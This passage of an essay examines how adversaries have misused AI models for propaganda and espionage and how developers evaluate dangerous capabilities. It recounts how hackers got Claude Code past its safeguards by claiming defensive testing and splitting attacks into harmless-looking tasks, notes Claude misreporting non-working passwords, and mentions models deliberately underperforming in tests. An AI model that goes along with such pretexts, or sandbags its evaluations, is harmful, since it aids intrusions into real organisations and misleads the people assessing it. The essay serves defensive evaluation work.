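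One Russian operation accidentally came close to testing what a model's writing contributes. A ChatGPT user generated seven tweets from a single prompt, and OpenAI found six of them on different X accounts. The most popular received more than 150,000 views on an account with over 600,000 followers, while the least popular received 57 views on an account with 827 followers. Six tweets are a small sample, and their wording differed, but wording is unlikely to explain a more than 2,600-fold gap in views.

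Long articles did better than social media posts in two other operations. A user probably in Russia generated articles about African politics that appeared on established news sites under the name Dr Manuel Godsin, an academic who seems not to exist. OpenAI counted 53 articles under that name, though ChatGPT may not have written them all. An operation defending a Russian cult leader placed articles on Argentine news sites, while its typical Facebook post drew fewer than ten reactions. In both cases the articles gave the propagandists access to the news sites' readers, although Lohn had doubted that propagandists would want many long articles.

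These operators put some effort into hiding the model's role. They asked it to avoid long dashes, which many readers associate with AI, or removed them afterwards. The user who wrote about Africa gave the model a manager's edits and detailed comments in Russian. This shows that real operators use a cycle of prompting and revision like the one CSET's team used, but not that they are better at it.

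OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (August 2026) describes an operation that relied much less on AI writing. It centred on a fake research organisation, the International Burke Institute, whose website claimed Noam Chomsky and Francis Fukuyama among its experts. OpenAI checked 36 of the site's articles and found that the operators had copied 34 from elsewhere. They used ChatGPT mainly to write posts advertising the site, and most of those posts had few views. The operators' Telegram channels did better, with 10,000 to 20,000 followers each. Investigators discovered the operation through its AI-generated posts, so using ChatGPT may have hurt the operators more than it helped them.

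### An espionage campaign run largely by a model

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (October 2025) reported that the cyber activity OpenAI had disrupted followed well-known patterns. A month later, Anthropic described a campaign in which a model had a much larger role. It said that a group of hackers, which it calls GTG-1002, had used its programming agent, Claude Code, against about 30 organisations and had broken into a small number of them. Anthropic was highly confident that the Chinese state sponsored the group.

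Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work, and that people stepped in at perhaps four to six important decisions per campaign. The hackers told Claude it was running defensive tests for a security firm, and split the attack into small tasks that looked harmless on their own. They also built a scaffold that connected Claude to security tools, most of them standard and freely available. This case is the strongest evidence here that a dedicated adversary will put real skill into elicitation.

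The 80% to 90% figure doesn't measure how much the attack depended on people, because an agent that works at high speed can take most of the actions while people make the few choices that decide whether an attack succeeds. Claude also made mistakes that the hackers had to catch. It claimed to have found passwords that did not work, and it presented public information as secret. Anthropic considered such errors an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

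Outside security specialists complained that Anthropic had published almost none of the technical traces that defenders use to recognise an attacker, so nobody else could check its account. Some also doubted that Claude had done much that existing automated tools could not. Both criticisms are fair, but neither is a reason to doubt that the campaign happened. The targets were real organisations, unlike AISI's simulated networks, so even a few successful intrusions are significant.

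With about 30 targets, the hackers could also tolerate a model that usually failed. If it had an independent 10% chance of success against each target, they would have a 96% chance of at least one success.

OpenAI's 2026 report includes a smaller case in which the model mainly supplied language. People using accounts that probably originated in China had ChatGPT draft English emails to American state officials and policy analysts in the name of a Hong Kong consulting company. They also asked for guidance on face-swapping software. Fluent English helps a foreign intelligence service approach strangers, but people were making such approaches long before language models existed.

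### Why the gains may be small

Apart from GTG-1002, most of these adversaries used a model to do familiar work faster. Romance fraud, false news sites and fake accounts are older than GPT-3. The hardest part was often reaching people, which better writing does not solve. Doppelganger, an earlier Russian campaign, had also experimented with AI. According to CyberScoop, Meta said the campaign's false outlets had received little attention from real users on Meta's platforms.

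The savings Musser calculated shrink when other expenses are included, and Musser notes that maintaining fake accounts may cost more than writing the posts. If writing makes up 20% of an operation's budget, a model that cuts the cost of writing by 70% reduces the total by only 14%. Even a model that wrote perfectly for free could save no more than 20%. So even if CSET underestimated how well GPT-3 could write, its estimate of how much the model would help a propagandist may not have been much too low.

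This argument is weaker if models also help with the other work. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes accounts, probably in China, that used ChatGPT to write posts stirring up American opposition to data centres. The same accounts asked for code to automate logging in and managing interactions on several platforms. That code is for distributing posts, so CSET's writing tasks could not have measured its value. It seems to have helped little here. PC Gamer's *OpenAI says it busted a shadowy Chinese operation* (2026) described the result as "basically nothing" in its headline.

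The small effects of propaganda campaigns are poor evidence about cyber operations, because espionage does not depend on getting people's attention. An intruder needs access to a network, and a model that can search for weaknesses may provide it.

### What the companies cannot see

Nearly all these cases come from companies that examined accounts on their own services. OpenAI learned that the Chinese teams were using open-weight models only because one user asked ChatGPT to edit reports about them. If the user had edited those reports with DeepSeek, OpenAI might know nothing about the programme. Some of Wack and colleagues' best evidence likewise came from operators who mistakenly published the model's notes. Careful adversaries make fewer such mistakes, so the record probably underrepresents them.

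A company's reports can greatly understate the share of operations that are skilled. Suppose 80 operations use the company's model and 20 others, which are more skilled, run their own. If the company detects half of the first group and one operation in the second, its reports will cover 41 operations, and only about 2% of those will be skilled, compared with a true share of 20%. Reading the reports more closely would not correct this, because the undetected operations are not in them.

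In *Report on the Malicious Uses of AI*, the security expert Schneier (2025) predicted in June 2025 that threat actors would be running models on their own computers within a year, where the companies could not see them. In August 2026, OpenAI was still finding operations on its own service, so the move is at least incomplete. Some adversaries may stay on commercial services because they are convenient or because the models there perform better. The user in China kept returning to ChatGPT even though colleagues were reportedly using other models.

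The missing cases matter less for propaganda than for espionage. A propaganda campaign has to show its messages to the public, so one that persuaded millions of people would be hard to hide completely, even if nobody could prove that a model wrote the text. Successful espionage, by contrast, depends on staying hidden. Reports of failed or clumsy campaigns are therefore reasonable evidence that AI propaganda has not yet reached huge audiences, but weak evidence that hackers have gained little.

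The record of observed operations is least informative about adversaries' use of private data. None of the operations described here is known to have trained a model on its own records of which messages worked. Musser's figures suggest that fine-tuning would be cheap, and the persuasion experiments found that such records can help, especially with weaker models. If an agency trained a model this way on its own computers, OpenAI and Anthropic would have nothing to find, and the posts would not show how the agency had chosen the words.

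## How evaluators allow for adversaries stronger than their testers

Company reports probably miss the most careful adversaries, so evaluators must allow for people whose methods they have never seen. They can design a test around a particular adversary, give the testers more than that adversary would have, add a safety margin to the result, or repeat the test as methods improve. OpenAI's policy includes some form of all four, and each fails in different circumstances.

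### Matching the test to a stated adversary

To interpret a score, readers need to know what kind of adversary the testers meant to imitate. If one developer allows five attempts at each task and another allows 100, the second model may score higher only because its testers assumed a more patient attacker. If testers describe the adversary first, they can use that description to set the number of attempts, set the budget and choose participants. Readers who disagree with those choices can then identify which assumption they think is wrong.

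*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (James Zhang, 2026), a master's project at Tsinghua University, proposes a standard form for such descriptions. This Zhang is not the one who led the biology trial with novices. The taxonomy has six attributes, each with four or five tiers. The table shows the lowest and highest tiers for each attribute, and the tiers Zhang assigns to two invented adversaries.

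| Attribute | Lowest tier | Highest tier | Graduate researcher | Criminal group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skill with AI | Prompts through existing services | Advances the whole field | 2 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Knowledge of the subject | None | Mastery | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Organisation | One person or a small cluster | Institution of 100 or more people | 1 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Infrastructure | Publicly available resources | Large permanent facilities | 2 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
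| Money | Under $1,000 | Over $10 million | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Time | Under 24 hours | Over six months | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 |

The researcher has graduate training in microbiology, works alone with access to a shared university laboratory, and has been planning for months. The criminal group has five members who want money quickly. They require different tests, although both might pass for "moderately capable". The researcher already knows the subject, so Zhang suggests testing whether the model helps with planning, and recruiting participants with doctorates instead of undergraduates. The criminals are better at using AI but know less about their targets, so a test for them should measure how much the model speeds up research on a target over several sessions.

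Testers can also build an adversary's knowledge into the task. If the adversary could do the first three steps unaided, the test can provide the results of those steps and begin at the fourth. Otherwise the model may fail at a step where the adversary would not have needed its help.

The tiers are numbered, but assigning them still takes judgement, even in Zhang's own examples. He writes that the researcher has little experience beyond consumer chatbots, which fits the lowest tier of skill with AI, but he assigns the second tier, which is for people who run a model themselves. He also puts the criminals, who rent their infrastructure, in the tier for people who control their own. The first discrepancy would change the test considerably, because someone who can run an open-weight model privately can choose one that does not refuse.

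Some tiers also rest on better evidence than others. Zhang based the money tiers on what real attacks cost. Nearly all of 40 terrorist plots in Western Europe cost less than $50,000, while the attacks of 11 September 2001 cost about $900,000 in today's money. He based the tiers for hackers' time on records of how long intruders stayed inside a network before anyone detected them. As he acknowledges, this leaves out the time they spent preparing, when a model might help most.

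Matching testers to an adversary works best when evaluators know the adversary well and have the resources to imitate it. Neither is true of a state. Zhang reports that in February 2026, after extensive evaluations, Anthropic could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help "moderately-resourced state programs" develop weapons of mass destruction. With a more detailed profile, Anthropic's testers would have known what such a programme has, but they would still have lacked its staff and records.

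### Time to learn the test

Even participants with the right skills may do badly at first because they do not know the test's software, equipment or rules. Zhang argues that a short study can therefore understate what an adversary could do with the same model.

The size of the effect depends on how much time people have left after learning the tools. A tester who spends three of eight hours learning them loses 38% of the available time and has five hours left for the task. An adversary who works full-time for three months has about 520 hours, so the same three hours are only 0.6% of the total. Multiplying the tester's result by the ratio of total hours would not account for this difference.

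Zhang cites no experiment that measures warm-up on its own. In the biology trial with written questions, people with models kept improving from one half-hour to the next. This fits the argument, but they may have been making progress on the question instead of getting used to the setting. Researchers could separate the two effects by giving participants a practice task first, or by setting the tasks in random order and comparing each person's early and late results. A practice session would also be an easy way to correct for warm-up. It should teach only what the adversary would know or have time to learn, since otherwise participants would get training that the adversary might lack.

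### What developers' policies promise

Most large developers have published a policy on which capabilities would require stronger safeguards. In its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI aims to approximate everything that the relevant adversary could extract from a model. Its testers should use the most capable settings, a version of the model that almost never refuses, and the best available scaffolds. They should also fine-tune the model if OpenAI intends to release the parameters.

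OpenAI treats the result of any single round of elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling". It commits to including this uncertainty in its assessments and to repeating evaluations as needed when methods improve. The section on elicitation does not specify how large a margin to allow or when to repeat the evaluations, so an outsider could not easily show that OpenAI had broken either commitment.

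These commitments do not cover the subject of CSET's study. OpenAI's framework covers only severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework in 2025, saying the risks did not fit this definition. The company now handles political manipulation through its usage rules and misuse investigations. A developer can therefore follow the framework without estimating what a well-funded propaganda agency could get from its model.

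OpenAI (2026) still called the framework the foundation of its approach in May 2026. By August the company was rewriting it, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), so the wording on elicitation may change.

Other developers describe adversaries in less detail. Zhang collected every description of a threat actor that twelve companies' policies gave, as of April 2026, for cyberattacks and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Cohere, NAVER and Nvidia described no threat actor in either area. The start-up Magic gave the most precise description, a talented computer science undergraduate with three months and $1 million of computing.

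Microsoft, as Zhang quotes it, wants the resources spent on elicitation "extrapolated out to those available to actors". Applying this sensible rule requires a figure for the actors' resources, but in Microsoft's policy Zhang found descriptions such as "low-skilled actor" and "a well-resourced and expert actor". Google DeepMind similarly refers to "low to medium resourced actors" for weapons and "well-resourced state actors" for cyberattacks. Anthropic gives an undergraduate degree in science or engineering as an example of a basic technical background, and for novel weapons it refers to "moderately resourced expert-backed teams". One evaluator could take "moderately resourced" to mean $50,000 and another $5 million, and both could believe they had followed the policy.

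Zhang also points out that major developers of open-weight models, such as DeepSeek and MiniMax, have mostly not published such descriptions. These developers arguably need them more, because they cannot withdraw a model after somebody finds a better way to misuse it.

### Giving testers more than the adversary has

Evaluators do not have to imitate an adversary exactly if they can be sure that their testers are at least as capable. *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, from the AI safety non-profit Redwood Research, calls such testers a bounding adversary and gives the example of 100 full-time contractors who stand in for lone terrorists. The contractors probably outnumber the lone terrorists who might use the model, and each is likely to be more skilled. If the contractors fail, lone terrorists with the same access will probably fail too.

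This avoids the hardest part of matching, which is estimating how much an adversary would spend. If the testers can spend $30,000, they don't need to know whether a terrorist would spend $4,000 or $9,000.

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to a hypothetical developer. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence for each step, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The developer accepts that its model could do serious harm and argues that its safeguards keep the risk acceptable. The adversary has little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000.

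The developer hires contractors for their skill at getting around safeguards and gives each at least as much access, information and money as a novice would have. The contractors may buy methods on the black market. They can attempt harmful requests in any order, so they can start with the easiest, and they receive a score for each answer they submit. A real novice would have to make requests in the order the project required and would often not know whether an answer was right.

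Clymer and colleagues also try to make sure the testers want to succeed. Employees who own shares in the developer may prefer not to find a reason to delay a release, and anybody may get bored after weeks of failure. The developer therefore pays a bonus for success, replaces contractors who do much worse than the others, and excludes from the team anyone with a financial interest in the release.

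The test measures how much time the safeguards cost an attacker, and a formula then converts this into risk:

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here a is the expected number of attempts in a year, D is the expected damage from a success, f(t) describes how long attackers are willing to work, and p(t) is the chance that somebody who works for time t succeeds. The safeguards change only p(t). If an attacker needs r answers and would make Q requests a day to an unprotected model, and if evading the safeguards takes E(r) extra days, then

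p_protected(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unprotected(r/Q)

With safeguards in place, the attacker reaches the same chance of success, but later. Suppose a novice needs 60 answers and makes two requests a day, which takes 30 days. The contractors need another 40 days to get past the safeguards, bringing the total to 70. If 40% of novices would persist for 30 days but only 10% for 70, the safeguards cut the number who get all 60 answers by three-quarters. Real novices might need 80 extra days instead of 40, and perhaps only 4% would last that long. The developer's figure of 10% would then be two and a half times too high, which errs on the side of caution.

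Clymer and colleagues warn that overly conservative evaluations risk "crying wolf" and burdening companies for no good reason. They also call their formula a toy model with highly uncertain inputs. Experts estimate the number of attempts and the attackers' patience, so excellent testers improve only one part of the result.

The larger weakness is that a company can give its testers only some of the advantages a strong adversary has. It can easily outspend a novice with $30,000 but not an intelligence service, and money alone cannot provide some advantages. Testers cannot legally use stolen identities to open new accounts, for instance, so the developer in the example asks experts to estimate how much illegal methods would help. A similar estimate for a state's private data or secret techniques would be close to a guess.

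### Adding a margin

A safety margin can cover advantages that no tester can reproduce. If a model would need stronger safeguards at a score of 60%, a developer with a 15-point margin applies them at 45%. The rule is simple and needs no extra testing, and the developer can set it before anyone has seen a result. The developer also doesn't have to guess which advantage an adversary has, because the margin covers gains from any source, such as better prompts or better data, as long as they total no more than 15 points.

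It is hard to choose a safety margin because the gains vary so much between tasks. A new scaffold raised GPT-4 Turbo's success at exploiting software flaws by 66 points, while a token budget hundreds of times larger raised scores on medical conversations by 0.3. A margin big enough for the first case would be far too large for the second. The same gain in points is also a bigger relative change when the starting score is low. A model that rises from 1% to 6% becomes six times as successful, while one that rises from 80% to 85% is barely more successful than before.

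Evaluators could base the margin on past mistakes by retesting models from a year ago with today's methods and measuring how far the original scores fell short. If 19 of 20 shortfalls on similar tasks were below 12 points, a margin of 12 would have some basis. However, newer models gain more from long runs than older ones did, so last year's shortfalls may be too small for this year's model. The measured shortfalls also reflect only published methods.

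Margins are easier to defend when evaluators extend a measured trend a short way. If success has risen steadily up to 50 million tokens, an estimate for 100 million is reasonable. Microsoft's rule about extrapolating resources fits this case well but gives little guidance on private data, where there is usually no trend to extend.

OpenAI's framework comes close to an explicit safety margin in one case, when a model might deliberately underperform in tests. OpenAI suggests either using an elicitation method that overcomes the problem or adopting a conservative upper bound on the model's results. Redwood also accepts imperfect elicitation if a safety margin makes up the difference, but neither document explains how to calculate the margin.

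### Testing again as methods improve

A margin that is adequate at release may be too small a year later, after thousands of researchers have published better scaffolds and training methods. Even 100 excellent contractors would not invent everything the field will, and Redwood admits that a developer probably cannot find a stand-in for "the entirety of the ML [machine learning] research community".

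Redwood addresses this by dividing time into short periods in which little changes. At the start of each period, the testers read what others have published and run the evaluation again. They only have to use published methods as well as a lone attacker could, which is far easier than outdoing the whole research community. Repeating the evaluation also corrects both overestimates and underestimates, whereas adding a margin always raises the estimate.

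Retesting helps only if the developer can act on a bad result. A company that keeps a model on its own servers can improve the safeguards or restrict access. Once the company has released the parameters, a new test can only show how dangerous the copies have become. Developers of open-weight models therefore have to forecast adversaries' future methods before release, so they again face the problem of choosing a margin. Retesting also cannot cover techniques that a state has kept secret.

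Tests must also be frequent enough. Clymer and colleagues simulated the release of a method that defeated all of a model's safeguards. With their example figures, the risk took three months to rise above the acceptable level, because novices need time to carry out an attack. If the developer needs a month to respond, it has two months to notice the method. It would therefore have to test at least every two months, and the testers would have to find the method in the first test after its release. Clymer and colleagues instead recommend continuous testing, with people who search public forums and black markets as an attacker would. They concede that responding this way would be too slow for an attack that takes only a few days.

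In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, published on 7 August 2026, OpenAI reported that it could not rule out that its Astra model had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity, the highest in its framework. By announcing this before it had a firm answer, OpenAI in effect allowed a margin for uncertainty. Less than a month later, after further evaluations, it concluded in *Path to Astra* (1 September) that the model did meet the level. By OpenAI's account, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step, if it has the right tools and access.

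The two judgements were made only 25 days apart. That is a good reason to test more than once, but it doesn't measure an elicitation gap. A second round can change a rating because the testers found better methods, or because the first round covered too few tasks to settle the question.

### Correcting a result step by step

Evaluators can combine these approaches by listing how a study and an adversary differ, then checking what evidence exists for each difference. For example, a team might test an open-weight model on 200 exercises in finding security flaws. The model makes one attempt at each and solves 100, or 50%. The adversary is a criminal group of five people with $200,000 and one month.

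| Difference | Study | Adversary | Evidence for the effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours spent on prompts and tools | 80 | 800 | Unknown |
| Attempts at each task | 1 | 10 | Measured: nine more attempts solve 20 of the 100 failed tasks |
| Computing, in tokens per attempt | 5 million | 50 million | Borrowed: in another experiment, long runs solved 25% of the tasks that a similar model had failed |
| Data | Published exercises | Notes from earlier break-ins | Unknown |
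| Tasks | Exercises without defenders | Companies that watch their networks | Unknown, but probably lowers success |

The measured correction is the most reliable, because it comes from the same model and tasks. It raises the total from 100 to 120, or 60%.

The borrowed correction needs more caution. Longer runs would add 25 tasks if this model responds to them as the other one did, but they might add none. When government institutes doubled the token budget of an open-weight model on professional-level security tasks, the model solved almost no more of them. A borrowed figure should come from a model of about the same age and ability, on tasks of about the same length, and the report should name the source so readers can judge how similar the two cases are.

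The team has no basis for estimating how much an adversary would gain from more hours and data, so it should leave both out of the corrected score and list them beside it. It could reduce the uncertainty about hours by asking an experienced security specialist to spend a week on a random sample of the failed tasks.

The last row does not change the score on the exercises, but it is why a corrected score of 60% does not mean the group would break into 60% of its targets.

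### Why gains cannot simply be added

It is tempting to add the 20 tasks gained from extra attempts to the 25 gained from longer ones and report 45. That is right only if the two methods solve entirely different tasks. The number that at least one of them solves is

20 + 25 − overlap

where the overlap is the number of tasks that both would solve. It can be anything from 0 to 20, so an adversary who tries both methods separately solves between 25 and 45 of the failed tasks. The team's corrected score would be between 62.5% and 72.5%, if the borrowed figure holds.

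If the two methods' successes were unrelated, the expected overlap would be 5 and the total 40. The overlap is probably larger, because almost any improvement tends to solve the tasks the model had already nearly solved. In the experiment with Qwen on high school puzzles, better prompts added less than one task to what plain retrying achieved.

However, an adversary who uses the methods together could solve more than 45 of the tasks, and in principle all 100. Suppose a task takes 20 million tokens to finish and the model gets it right one time in ten. Ten attempts of 5 million tokens will all fail because none reaches the end. A single attempt of 50 million tokens has a 10% chance of success, but ten such attempts have a 65% chance. The combination will therefore often solve a task that either method alone would usually fail to solve.

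Methods can also interfere with each other. For example, a scaffold designed for the original model may work less well after fine-tuning. An adversary who notices this can go back to using the methods separately, and so loses mainly time and money.

Cost also limits the combinations. If a short attempt of 5 million tokens costs $1 and the price rises in proportion to length, ten short attempts and one long one cost $20 per task, while ten long attempts cost $100. The team could make ten long attempts at each of the 80 tasks it has not yet solved for $8,000. It could then replace the borrowed figure with a measured one that includes the effect of combining the two methods. Because $8,000 is a small part of the adversary's $200,000 budget, the team would have little reason to rely on a guess.

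### Whether any model would pass

If evaluators keep adding attempts, experts and data to the imagined adversary, they can make almost any model look dangerous. Suppose each attempt at a harmful task costs $10 and gives the model a one in a million chance of completing it. An adversary with unlimited money would almost certainly succeed. A developer could reasonably complain that no model would pass such a test and that the result would not help anyone choose between models.

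Evaluators can answer this objection by stating which adversary and budget their result assumes. At $10 per attempt, an adversary with $50,000 can make 5,000 attempts and has a 0.5% chance of success. A 50% chance would take about 693,000 attempts and $6.9 million. Someone with that much money might do better to hire specialists, in which case the model adds little to the danger. Calling a model "dangerous" without specifying the adversary is therefore an incomplete result, because the same model can be a serious concern for one adversary and almost irrelevant for another.

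A developer that states which adversary it is testing for can abuse the process by choosing a weak one. If a model shows strong capabilities when experts use it, the company could decide afterwards that it had been worried only about novices. Zhang's remedy comes from medicine and economics, where researchers often register their plans before they collect data. Developers would publish the profile of the adversary before the evaluation, an outside body would check that the test followed it, and a public register would show which kinds of adversary nobody had tested for.

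Nobody has yet set up such a register, but a developer can do part of this alone by reporting results for several budgets. In the worked example, the team could publish 50% for one attempt and 60% for ten, with the cost of each. Someone worried about a richer group than the team had in mind would then know the largest budget the team had tested.
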